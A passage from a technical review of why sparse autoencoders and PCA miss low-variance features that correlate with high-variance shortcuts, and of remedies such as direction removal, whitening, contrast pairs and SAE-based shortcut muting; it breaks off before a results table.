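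Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs, where it adds an amount $a$ along a direction perpendicular to everything else. Without an entry for the feature, each of those inputs has an error of $a^2$. With an entry of value $z$, the cost is $(a-z)^2 + Lz$, which is smallest at $z = a - L/2$ and then equals $aL - L^2/4$. The average saving is therefore

$$p\left[a^2 - aL + \tfrac{L^2}{4}\right] = p\left(a-\tfrac L2\right)^2.$$

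If $a$ is at most $L/2$, the best value is zero and the entry saves nothing.

With $p=0.5$ and $L=1$, an entry for a feature of amplitude 3 lowers the loss by 3.125, and an entry for a feature of amplitude 0.7 lowers it by 0.02. The stronger feature has 18 times the variance, but its entry lowers the loss by 156 times as much, so the penalty increases the stronger feature's advantage.

This calculation leaves out the decoder's bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, a constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The bias can absorb the average of a common feature. If it adjusts freely, the saving becomes

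$$p(1-p)\left(a - \frac{L}{2(1-p)}\right)^2,$$

and the threshold rises to $L/(2(1-p))$. That hardly matters for a rare feature. At $p=0.5$, however, the threshold doubles to $L$, so the feature of amplitude 0.7 gets no entry at all. The result agrees with a general condition from Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*: another entry can't reduce the loss once every input's reconstruction error has a length of at most $L/2$. In the toy layer $3s\,u + 1c\,v$, considering each feature on its own, the bird $c$ is worth an entry only if $L$ is below 2, and the background $s$ if $L$ is below 6.

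The sparsity penalty also shrinks the values of the features that stay active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found that re-estimating the sizes of these values raised them by 22.5% in an SAE trained with the penalty on a small synthetic network.

Many newer SAEs have no such penalty. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. It has no fixed threshold, and Bal's re-estimation changed the values by only 0.05%. But it still sets a weak feature to zero whenever $k$ stronger ones are active.

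A dictionary that is too small for all the features has to leave some out. If the features are isolated, the loss is lowest when the dictionary includes the strong and common ones, because representing these reduces the loss most. Without a sparsity penalty, representing a feature reduces the loss by that feature's variance, so the smallest dictionaries would favour the same features as PCA.

### How sparsity can help

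An SAE can also find a feature that PCA would rank low. A feature of amplitude 3 that is active on 1% of inputs has a variance of 0.09. The feature of amplitude 0.7 that is active on half of them has a variance of 0.12, so PCA ranks it higher. With $L=1$, adding a dictionary entry for the rare feature lowers the SAE's loss by about 0.06, while adding one for the common feature doesn't lower it at all.

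An SAE can also separate features of equal strength. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built 50-dimensional activations from four features of the same amplitude, one active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four entries recovered all four directions perfectly when the features occurred independently. PCA couldn't have done this reliably, because three of the features have the same variance and any three perpendicular directions in the space they span would fit equally well.

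These advantages depend on features being off most of the time, but every photograph in Waterbirds has a background. Dorrell derives that, for activations that vary along a single direction, a feature active on more than half of the inputs gets two entries pointing in opposite directions, at least when the penalty is small. This matches pairs of entries that other researchers had found in the language model Gemma 2.

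Large dictionaries have a different problem, because one entry for a combination of features can have a lower sparsity penalty than two separate entries. In the toy layer, a waterbird on water lies at $3u+v$. Separate entries for background and bird need values of 3 and 1, which add up to 4, while a single entry pointing along $3u+v$ needs a value of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. An SAE with enough entries would therefore use four, one for each combination of bird and background. Each would have a cosine of 0.95 with the background direction and 0.32 with the bird direction, up to sign. Someone inspecting them one at a time could easily conclude that the layer represents only backgrounds.

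Dorrell extends this argument to an unlimited dictionary, where there is always a best solution that uses a single entry for each input. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the bias can share an entry.

### Tests on known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested four common types of SAE by training them on synthetic data built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation vector combined about 20 of them in similar amounts. Each SAE had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries per input, to match the data.

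In the more realistic version, the most common feature was active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

The scores can differ this much because the most frequent 9% of features in this design account for nearly 60% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the activations fairly well without finding most of the other features.

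Frequency was only part of the problem. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none (one found three of the 3,200) while still explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many features can be active for each input leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the data.

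They also found that standard evaluations would miss such a failure. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, forcing the dictionary directions to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, where ordinary SAEs scored 0.90, and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts in the model, where ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

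The synthetic features had similar amplitudes and were equally complex, so the experiment supports the role of $p$ in the saving formula but provides little evidence about simplicity. Its results don't apply directly to Waterbirds, where every image contains both a background and a bird.

### A stable cue and a varied behaviour

The number of directions a feature occupies may matter more. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers a behaviour that always comes with a simple cue. For example, a language model may often write "wait" when it reasons step by step. The word looks much the same each time, but the reasoning can take many forms.

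Their model of an activation vector is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the cue's direction and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $m$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. They assume the best case, in which the dictionary already has an entry for each direction. The SAE then gives the cue a value of $a - L/2$, as in the calculation for an isolated feature. The behaviour's typical size along any one direction is only $b/\sqrt m$, so when $m$ is large, nearly all of it falls below the threshold. The average squared size of what the SAE keeps is at most

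$$b^2\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{e^{-r^2/2}}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{L\sqrt m}{2b}.$$

When $a=b=3$ and $L=1$, the cue and the behaviour contribute equally to the activations, and the SAE keeps 69% of the cue's squared size. For the behaviour, an exact calculation gives 40% if it varies over 10 directions, 3% if it varies over 100, and almost none if it varies over 1,000. TopK has a similar bias. With 10 active entries and 1,000 directions, it can keep at most 17% of the behaviour on average.

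The theory assumes that the behaviour averages to zero along every direction, so no single dictionary entry could represent it. A real intended feature might vary in this way but also have a consistent direction, as parity did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. The theory also assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas a trained SAE could learn entries for common forms of the behaviour.

Ma and colleagues also tested SAE entries that seemed to detect reasoning in several language models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 entries whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activated each entry. Between 45% and 90% of the entries responded, although these figures include small effects.

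Researchers tested 248 of the remaining entries by giving another language model up to ten rounds to write counterexamples, either ordinary text that activated the entry or paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine detector of reasoning.

The experiment shows that entries which look like detectors of a complex behaviour often respond to something simpler. A persistent search might find counterexamples for almost any entry, including useful ones, so finding them doesn't show that an entry is useless. The experiment also had no known reasoning direction that the SAE had failed to find, so it leaves open whether the model represents the behaviour in a form that an SAE could recover.

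Even a feature without random variation can cause problems for an SAE if it needs more than one direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly as points on a circle, which takes two directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the standard objective tends to split such a feature into many nearly identical entries, each covering a small part of it. The number of entries needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the feature's number of dimensions. In their experiments with circles, spheres and spirals, ordinary SAEs used tens to hundreds of entries for each shape.

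*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that many reported failures of sparse autoencoders come from interpreting dictionary entries one at a time when they make sense only as a group. If so, the intended feature may be present in the dictionary but harder to recognise than a shortcut that has its own entry.

### Absorbed and mixed features

Shortcuts and intended features are correlated in the training data, and SAEs can handle correlated features badly in two ways.

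Absorption happens when one feature occurs only together with another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a faithful SAE would activate one entry for "short" and another for "starts with S". If both have amplitude 1 and perpendicular directions, the penalty is about $2L$. A single entry pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of about $1.41L$. The SAE therefore tends to put both features into the "short" entry and switch off the "starts with S" entry for that word.

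Chanin and colleagues found absorption in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. One entry seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive on "short". A separate entry for "short" supplied the missing information, and removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers.

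A dataset can create the same relationship by accident. If Waterbirds had no waterbirds on land, every waterbird would have a water background, just as every "short" starts with S. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can't have separate entries for two such features. It would instead tend to have one entry for water without a waterbird and another for a waterbird on water, so someone looking for the bird would find an entry that also contains the background.

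Dorrell's condition depends on which combinations occur, not how often, so a few waterbirds on land can be enough to make separate entries stable. Stable here means that no small change to the entries reduces the loss. Training may still produce different entries.

The other problem is hedging, in which an SAE with too few entries mixes part of a missing feature into an entry for a related one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed this with two features and a single entry. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of cases, the entry contained the second at about a quarter the strength of the first. When the features tended to occur separately, the entry contained a negative amount of the second. This mixing reduces the reconstruction error, and a higher sparsity penalty didn't prevent it in either case.

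| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Cause | One active entry incurs a smaller penalty than two | A mixture partly reconstructs a feature with no entry |
| Visible effect | A general entry is inactive where it should be active | An entry contains part of another feature |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |

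When the features were merely correlated, an SAE with two entries learned both correctly, whereas PCA would have mixed them. However, the correlation was only 0.13, compared with about 0.9 between bird and background in Waterbirds.

Language models have an unknown number of features, probably more than any dictionary has entries. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in these models by adding 64 entries to a trained SAE and checking whether the old entries moved along the new directions. The effect was much smaller in large dictionaries but remained even with 65,536 entries.

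Allowing too few active entries per input also causes mixing. In the synthetic data of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs with this restriction reconstructed activations better than a dictionary made of the true features, because each mixed entry covered several correlated features. Allowing too many can be just as bad. When Bal raised the limit in a TopK SAE from 4 to 13 active entries, reconstruction error fell by 97%, but the share of features recovered fell from 100% to 11%. In both experiments, choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have been a mistake.

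### When variance leaves entries unused

Some entries are never active. They receive no training signal through their own weights, so they can remain unused indefinitely. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same SAE settings on two models and found that almost no entries were unused with GPT-2, but more than 70% were unused with AlphaFold3, a protein structure model.

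Most of this difference comes from the average activation rather than from any feature. If $\mu$ is the average and $w$ an entry's encoder weights, the entry's response is

$$w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

When the average $\mu$ is large, the constant first term can be so negative that no input activates the entry. With TopK, entries with a large positive first term also fill the top $k$ places, which keeps the others inactive. On AlphaFold3, subtracting $\mu$ before training reduced the share of entries unused at the start from 98% to under 5%.

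High variance in a few directions caused the remaining cases. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, four of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance. Even with the average removed, 73% of the entries were unused at the start of training and about 58% at the end. An entry's response varies most if its weights line up with those four components, so TopK kept selecting the same few entries. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction left no unused entries at the start.

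A dominant shortcut could in principle have the same effect, but it would probably have to be far more dominant than the easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. Simon and colleagues measure concentration by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. They found serious problems only when it was below about 2% of the layer's width. If one feature accounts for half the variance in a 2,048-dimensional layer and the rest is spread evenly, the effective rank is about 90, or 4.4% of the width. Uneven variance in the rest would lower that figure, but none of the language models Simon and colleagues checked had a substantial problem after they removed the average.

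### Massive activations

Language models often have one direction with far more variance than the rest. At a few positions in a text, often including the first, a handful of activation values are enormous. These "massive activations" help create attention sinks, positions that draw a large share of the model's attention whatever the text contains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations caused 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models to lie along the first principal component.

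These activations are artefacts of how the models process text. They don't predict a label and they aren't shortcut features, but they show how a dominant direction can affect an SAE.

One effect is that the usual score becomes misleading. If the first component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1-w_1}.$$

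SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. Similarly, in the toy layer, where the background is the shortcut, an SAE that reconstructed the background perfectly but did not reconstruct the bird at all would still explain 90% of the variance.

A dominant direction also makes the most important entries unreliable. A single entry could represent the first component, but TopK doesn't penalise large values, so several entries that point partly along it can represent it equally well, and each training run produces a different set. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much removing each one harmed the language model. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from another random start, whereas about 27 would be expected among 50 entries chosen at random.

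Adding a small penalty on the sizes of the values raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 entries that reappeared in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Entries that are only partly aligned with a component need larger values to represent it, so they incur a larger penalty.

Delisle and Tan also propose a bypass that leaves the SAE's objective unchanged. They compute the first principal component, subtract each activation's projection onto it, and train the SAE on what remains. When they put the reconstruction back into the language model, they add the projection back so that the attention sinks keep working. In the models where important entries had been unusually unreliable, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside the first component also improved, by up to 33.9%.

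Even the ordinary SAEs reconstructed the variance outside the first component better than PCA did with 64 components, although they left 12–33% of it unexplained. This is some evidence that SAEs recover structure PCA misses, but reconstruction alone can't show that the entries correspond to real features.

Researchers can safely set aside the first component here because it is an artefact. If it were a shortcut correlated with the intended feature, removing it would also remove part of that feature, since PCA mixes correlated directions.

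### The missing direct test

No published study appears to test directly whether SAEs find shortcut features more easily than intended ones. Lampinen and colleagues knew which features were easy and which were hard, but they didn't use SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used known features but varied only their frequency, and Ma and colleagues had no independent record of what the SAE should have found.

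A direct test would need a network that represents both features, which researchers could confirm with balanced probes and interventions. The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy bit and a parity would be a good starting point. Each feature was present in about half the examples, though, which makes it harder for an SAE to recover, so the test should also include features present in perhaps 10%.

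The researchers would then have to train SAEs of several types and sizes, from several random starts, both on inputs where the features vary independently and on inputs where they usually agree. Comparing the results from the two sets of inputs would separate the effect of low variance from that of correlation.

They would also need a strict definition of success, because an entry can point in the right direction and still be useless as a detector. In one poorly trained SAE, Bal found that 17 of 22 features had a closely matching entry that was never active when the feature was present. Even in a well-trained SAE, this happened for 2 of 22 features.

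The most informative control would be to scale up the activations along the intended feature's direction until their variance matched the shortcut's, then retrain the SAE. If the SAE then found both features equally often, low variance would explain why it had found the intended feature less often before. If the intended feature remained hard to find, the cause would more likely be its intermediate results or the number of directions it occupies.

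The recovery threshold roughly predicts the result of such an experiment. If the total variance is 1 and each feature has one direction, the easy bit, with about 50% of the variance, moves the activations by ±0.71, and the parity, with 5%, moves them by ±0.22. Including the easy bit should then lower a standard SAE's loss at any penalty below 1.41, but including the parity should lower it only at penalties below 0.45. Between those values, the SAE would find only the easy feature.

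## Ways to find the low-variance feature

Lowering an SAE's sparsity penalty lets it represent weaker features, but doesn't separate a weak feature from a strong one that usually occurs with it. An alternative is to remove the strong feature and decompose what is left.

### Subtracting the dominant direction

The procedure takes a unit vector $d$ for the dominant feature, replaces each activation vector $h$ with $h-(d\cdot h)\,d$, and decomposes the result again. If both steps use PCA, the second step returns the second principal component of the original data, so repeating the decomposition adds nothing, and any benefit depends on how $d$ is chosen.

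In the toy layer $3s\,u+1c\,v$, with a correlation of 0.9 between background $s$ and bird $c$, removing the first principal component leaves

$$-0.88\,s + 0.96\,c.$$

This remainder has a correlation of only 0.40 with the bird. Removing the true background direction $u$ leaves exactly $c$.

The two directions might not be perpendicular. If they are 60 degrees apart, the bird direction is $0.5u+0.87v$, and the results change as follows:

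| Direction removed | Correlation of the remainder with the bird, perpendicular directions | Same, directions 60° apart |
|---|---|---|
| First component, correlated inputs | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Difference between water and land averages, correlated inputs | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| First component, independent features | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True background direction | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correlation between the features does far more damage than the angle between their directions. The angle still matters because removing $u$ also removes the part of the bird direction that lies along $u$. At 60 degrees the bird feature loses a quarter of its variance, and at 30 degrees it loses three quarters. *PaCE* (2024) avoids this loss with an oblique projection. For example, it splits an activation that means "red apple" into a "red" part and an "apple" part, then subtracts only the "red" part. The oblique projection restores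 the bird feature's full size but amplifies noise by the same factor. It also requires a direction for every feature worth keeping, and the split is not unique if those directions are linearly dependent.

Requiring zero correlation with the background is the wrong goal on biased data, because it limits how well what is left of the activations can correlate with the bird to the 0.44 in the table. Subtracting the difference between the water and land averages makes the remainder uncorrelated with the background, and the only combinations of $s$ and $c$ with that property are multiples of $c-0.9s$. Their correlation with the bird is $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}=0.44$. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the condition that the activations keep their covariance with the intended label. In the toy layer, this only rescales the remainder, so the correlation stays at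 0.44.

### Why repeated removal can make things worse

A common method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the shortcut, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from the representation, and repeats until no such classifier can predict the shortcut. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can destroy the intended feature even when the shortcut's direction is enough to predict the shortcut perfectly.

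Kumar and colleagues' argument concerns the classifier with the widest margin. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for gender and one for profession. Most people are at $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and a few are at $(3,-1)$ or $(-3,1)$. The gender coordinate alone separates the two genders perfectly with a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally gives a margin of 1.41, so the classifier uses profession too. Projecting out this diagonal direction moves everyone at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ to zero, which erases their profession along with their gender. Later projections can't restore it, and Kumar and colleagues show that enough projections can erase everything in the representation.

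In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) try to separate the shortcut from the intended feature by estimating both together. They fit one classifier for the shortcut and one for the intended label, and force the two weight vectors to be perpendicular. An inner loop removes directions for the intended feature until only shortcut information remains, which gives one shortcut direction. An outer loop removes that direction and starts again. The procedure stops when the next candidate direction no longer predicts the shortcut, or predicts the intended label better than the shortcut.

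They tested it on synthetic 20-dimensional activations with one known direction for each feature. After removal, they tried to reconstruct each feature by regression on new data in which the two features were uncorrelated. Their method preserved the intended feature, while the older methods removed part of it. This test met the method's assumption that the true directions are perpendicular. The method also did best on Waterbirds and CelebA, especially at high correlations. On text, it only matched the best alternatives, and the researchers suspect the features overlap there.

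Subtraction is also possible during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes one direction from the weight updates at each of several places in a network. Its proof assumes that the shortcut always pushes the weights in one direction, while the intended task pushes them in scattered directions with a small average. If the intended task also pushes them in a consistent direction, the method removes more of the task's contribution to the updates.

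### Recursion one input at a time

An SAE can do the subtraction separately for each input. The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. It picks the dictionary entry that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder for a set number of steps. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the entry just used.

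If the dictionary had entries for $u$ and $v$, the encoder would find the background first and the bird second, however strongly they correlate. But if it contains $3u+v$ instead, the first step reconstructs a waterbird on water completely and leaves nothing for the second step to find. The method recovered the structure of synthetic concept trees better than existing SAEs did, but concept trees pose a different problem from shortcuts.

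Splitting the data may work better than subtracting from it. *CRAFT* (2022) selects the 10% of images in which a concept is strongest, then decomposes their activations at an earlier layer to find more specific concepts. A similar split works well in the toy layer, where the sign of the first component matches the background on every input and can divide the images into two groups without labels. Within the water group, $s$ is constant and all the remaining variance, 0.19, comes from the bird, so PCA on that group returns $v$ exactly.

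Real water backgrounds differ from each other. If their strength varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the background would again have more variance than the bird within the group. The bird would still appear as a clean second component as long as this variation was unrelated to the type of bird. Of the methods that need no labels, this one seems the most promising for a shortcut with two distinct values, though the toy calculation is the only evidence for it here.

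### Whitening

Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has the same variance. If $\mu$ is the average activation, $E$ contains the principal components and $D$ their variances, the whitened activations are

$$z = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu).$$

Whitening removes the shortcut's advantage in variance, but it also leaves PCA with no basis for choosing among axes, because every direction in whitened data has the same variance. Finding the feature therefore requires another criterion, such as labels or sparsity. Researchers who whitened Waterbirds activations before fitting a new last layer used the bird labels for this.

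Dividing each feature by its standard deviation requires already knowing the features' directions. It also doesn't change the correlation between features, so PCA would still mix them.

Whitening also amplifies noise. Suppose the toy layer has independent features and 62 more directions that contain only noise, each with a variance of 0.01. The bird feature accounts for 9.4% of the total variance before whitening but only 1.6% afterwards, because whitening gives every noise direction the same variance as the bird feature. Discarding the lowest-variance directions before whitening would help, unless the intended feature is one of them.

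Whitening the correlated toy layer makes it easier for an SAE to tell waterbirds from landbirds on the same background, because it reduces the cosine between their activations from 0.8 to 0. But images where bird and background match now lie along one axis, and mismatched images lie along another, so a sparsity penalty still favours entries for the four combinations over separate entries for bird and background.

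Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Among other things, they measured how much removing selected SAE entries reduces a classifier's dependence on a shortcut such as gender. Whitening raised this score from 0.176 to 0.271 for SAEs with a standard sparsity penalty. It did not significantly change the score for TopK SAEs (0.311 to 0.304), which scored higher even without whitening than the whitened standard SAEs. Whitening also lowered the explained variance by about 5% in both types, and Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the SAEs may use some of their capacity on noise.

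Two other methods avoid ranking directions by variance, but they have related limits. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) ranks directions by how strongly they affect the network's output. This could move a low-variance but influential bird direction up the ranking, but if the network relies on the background, the background would still rank first. Concept whitening rotates whitened activations until each axis lines up with examples of a named concept. *ConceptBasis* (2026) points out that an airplane axis found this way also captures sky, and that no rotation can reduce the overlap between two concepts' directions.

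### Breaking the correlation in the data

If a researcher has labels for both features, the simplest correction is to use equal numbers of examples from each of the four combinations. PCA then no longer mixes the two directions. But in Waterbirds the smallest group has 56 images, so a balanced sample has only 224.

Comparing birds within each background makes better use of the data. The researcher subtracts the average activations of landbirds on water from those of waterbirds on water, does the same for land, and averages the two differences. The background cancels even though the groups have different sizes. Suppose the activations have 2,048 dimensions with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each. The estimated direction would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the true bird direction with all 4,795 images, and 0.74 with the balanced sample.

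Contrast pairs change only the intended feature. Pasting a waterbird and a landbird onto the same background gives a pair whose activations differ by $2v$. This requires no background labels, but it does require a way to edit the bird without changing anything else. The pair can also differ along a direction that represents a combination of bird and background, a problem similar to one in the experiments with unsupervised truth probes. Using water and land backgrounds equally often averages out this extra difference.

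Even with perfectly balanced data, a feature can have two different directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the direction along which a feature changes the activations from the direction a classifier should use to read it. Suppose the bird and background directions are 60 degrees apart, with $u$ the background direction and $v$ perpendicular to it. The difference between averages gives $0.5u+0.87v$, but a probe has to use $v$ alone to be unaffected by the background. Methods that force feature directions to be perpendicular, such as the one in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), can't correctly represent the direction along which the bird feature changes the activations, because it isn't perpendicular to $u$.

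Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, allow the direction itself to differ between groups. Their method, CARE, predicts the intended label from

$$\hat w_0\cdot h+\hat w_z^{\perp}\cdot h+b,$$

where $\hat w_0$ is a direction shared by all groups and $\hat w_z^{\perp}$ is a perpendicular correction for group $z$. It fits both parts at the same time.

One experiment compared methods for finding the direction in GPT-2 that represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects were in phrases with a relative clause. The test data reversed this pattern. At one layer, the difference between averages was right only 6.0% of the time and an ordinary linear probe 19.2%, while CARE's shared direction reached 84.5%. A version that found the shared direction first and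 the corrections afterwards reached 13.0%, so fitting them together mattered.

The improvement varied a lot between models. The shared direction reached 68.5% on Gemma-2B, but on a task about harmful requests it reached only 44.5% at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which is worse than guessing. The direction that predicts best is not always the best for changing the model's behaviour. In the GPT-2 test, shifting the activations along the difference between averages made the opposite verb form the more likely one, but shifting them along CARE's directions did not.

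Karlekar and colleagues also added known directions to real GPT-2 activations. They swapped the group corrections between groups to test whether the corrections contained part of the concept. The swap hardly changed accuracy when only the shared direction mattered, but reduced it sharply when each group had its own direction.

### Testing a known candidate

If the candidate feature has an exact definition, the researcher can use Lampinen and colleagues' regression on all patterns of the relevant input bits to measure everything a layer represents about those bits.

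For a parity of four random bits, the average activations for the 16 patterns can also be split into the effects of single bits, pairs, triples and all four bits. In the four-unit counting layer described earlier, single bits account for 91% of the variance, pairs and triples for 8%, and the parity for 1%. The split therefore separates the parity from the intermediate results used to compute it. But the number of patterns doubles with every additional bit, and the method doesn't work for a feature like "waterbird" because nobody can list the pixel patterns that define it.

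### Changing the dictionary

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss even strong features when several share too few dimensions. If two features with values of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, leaving only 0.2 in the SAE's input. The SAE then assigns 0.2 to the first feature and zero to the second.

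Their remedy gives each dimension of the activations its own weight in the reconstruction error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Gamma(x-\hat x)\|^2, \qquad \gamma_i=s_i^{\alpha},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\Gamma$ and $s_i$ is the variance of dimension $i$. They use variance as a sign that a dimension represents a single feature, so dimensions with more variance get larger weights. On synthetic data with 200 known features in 20 dimensions, this brought the SAE's values closer to the true ones when the features were not very sparse. In Pythia-160M it raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 points.

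However, the weights favor a high-variance shortcut over a weak intended feature. If the toy layer's two directions are its dimensions, leaving out the background adds 9 times as much to an ordinary SAE's loss as leaving out the bird. With $\alpha=1$, it adds 729 times as much. Setting $\alpha=-\tfrac12$ would make the two increases equal, but with the same risk of fitting noise as whitening.

Specialised SAEs target rare features. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a few examples from a subject area, search a large text collection for similar passages, and continue training a general SAE on those. A feature that appears in one general passage in 10,000 might appear in one in 100 of the selected ones, so an entry for it would reduce the average loss 100 times as much. But the feature's amplitude stays the same, so the method doesn't help with features too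 weak to be worth an entry at any frequency.

They also propose a "tilted" loss that emphasises the worst-reconstructed inputs:

$$\tilde L=\frac1t\log\!\left(\frac1N\sum_i e^{tL_i}\right).$$

If the loss is 0.1 on 95% of inputs and 1.0 on the rest, the average is 0.145, while the tilted loss with $t=10$ is 0.70. The rare inputs then get 99.8% of the weight in training. The tilted loss could help with waterbirds on land if the SAE reconstructs them badly, but missing a weak bird feature adds little to the loss on any image.

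Matryoshka SAEs and other multi-level methods train nested dictionaries. Each dictionary includes the entries of the smaller ones and is trained to reconstruct the activations as well as it can on its own. This discourages an SAE from breaking a general feature into many special cases. But the smallest dictionary still reduces its error most by representing strong, common features, so the bird would probably appear only in a larger one. Sarawatula and Klindt note that Matryoshka SAEs have the best scores on several interpretability tests despite reconstructing activations less well. In the experiments in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, SAEs trained hierarchically still failed to represent the concept trees faithfully.

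### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Since shortcuts are easy to find, another strategy is to identify the shortcut and remove it so that the model learns the intended feature in training. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) call their version SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on language-model activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession in every training example.

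SHIFT first estimates how much each SAE entry affects the classifier's loss $m$. Setting an entry's value $a$ to zero changes the loss by roughly

$$-a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

and a more accurate version averages the gradient over several values between $a$ and zero. A person then looks at the text that activates each influential entry, decides which entries are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero. Optionally, the classifier trains again on the same biased data.

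For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues examined 67 entries and removed 55. For Gemma-2-2B they examined 46 and removed 43. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Pythia: accuracy on profession | Pythia: agreement with gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| After removing entries | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
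| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Removing the same number of random entries did nothing. Removing individual neurons didn't work well either, even when the researchers chose the neurons using the balanced labels.

These are strong results for a shortcut that matched the label perfectly, but the task may be too easy to show that SAEs are useful, because single words such as "she" and "his" reveal gender. In later tests on the Pythia classifier, removing only the 10 entries from just after the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined words, gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Removing only the 45 entries from later in the model gave 58.5%. Deleting gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on an early layer gave 89.2% without an SAE. The experiment therefore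 shows that people can recognise and remove a word-level shortcut, but gives little evidence that they could do the same for one that the model has to compute from a whole passage.

Muhamed and colleagues repeated the Pythia experiment and reported that, before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with specialised SAEs and 76.0% with general ones. This comparison may not be fair, because they used the balanced labels to choose which entries to remove, whereas the 76.0% is identical to the result that Marks and colleagues got by human judgement. After retraining, the gap was only half a point (89.5% against 89.0%). The benefit was clearer when they cut the dictionaries to an eighth of their size. With retraining, the specialised version then reached 88.5% and the general one 57.1%.

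### Muting shortcut entries in image classifiers

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues replaced the human judge with a small number of labels. They trained an SAE on a classifier's next-to-last layer and calculated how strongly each entry correlated with the shortcut's presence. They then set the most correlated 1% of entries to zero and passed the reconstructed activations to the classifier's unchanged last layer.

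Besides Waterbirds, they used photographs of skin tumours in which coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases and almost none of the malignant ones. They compared their method with training a new last layer on the same labelled images:

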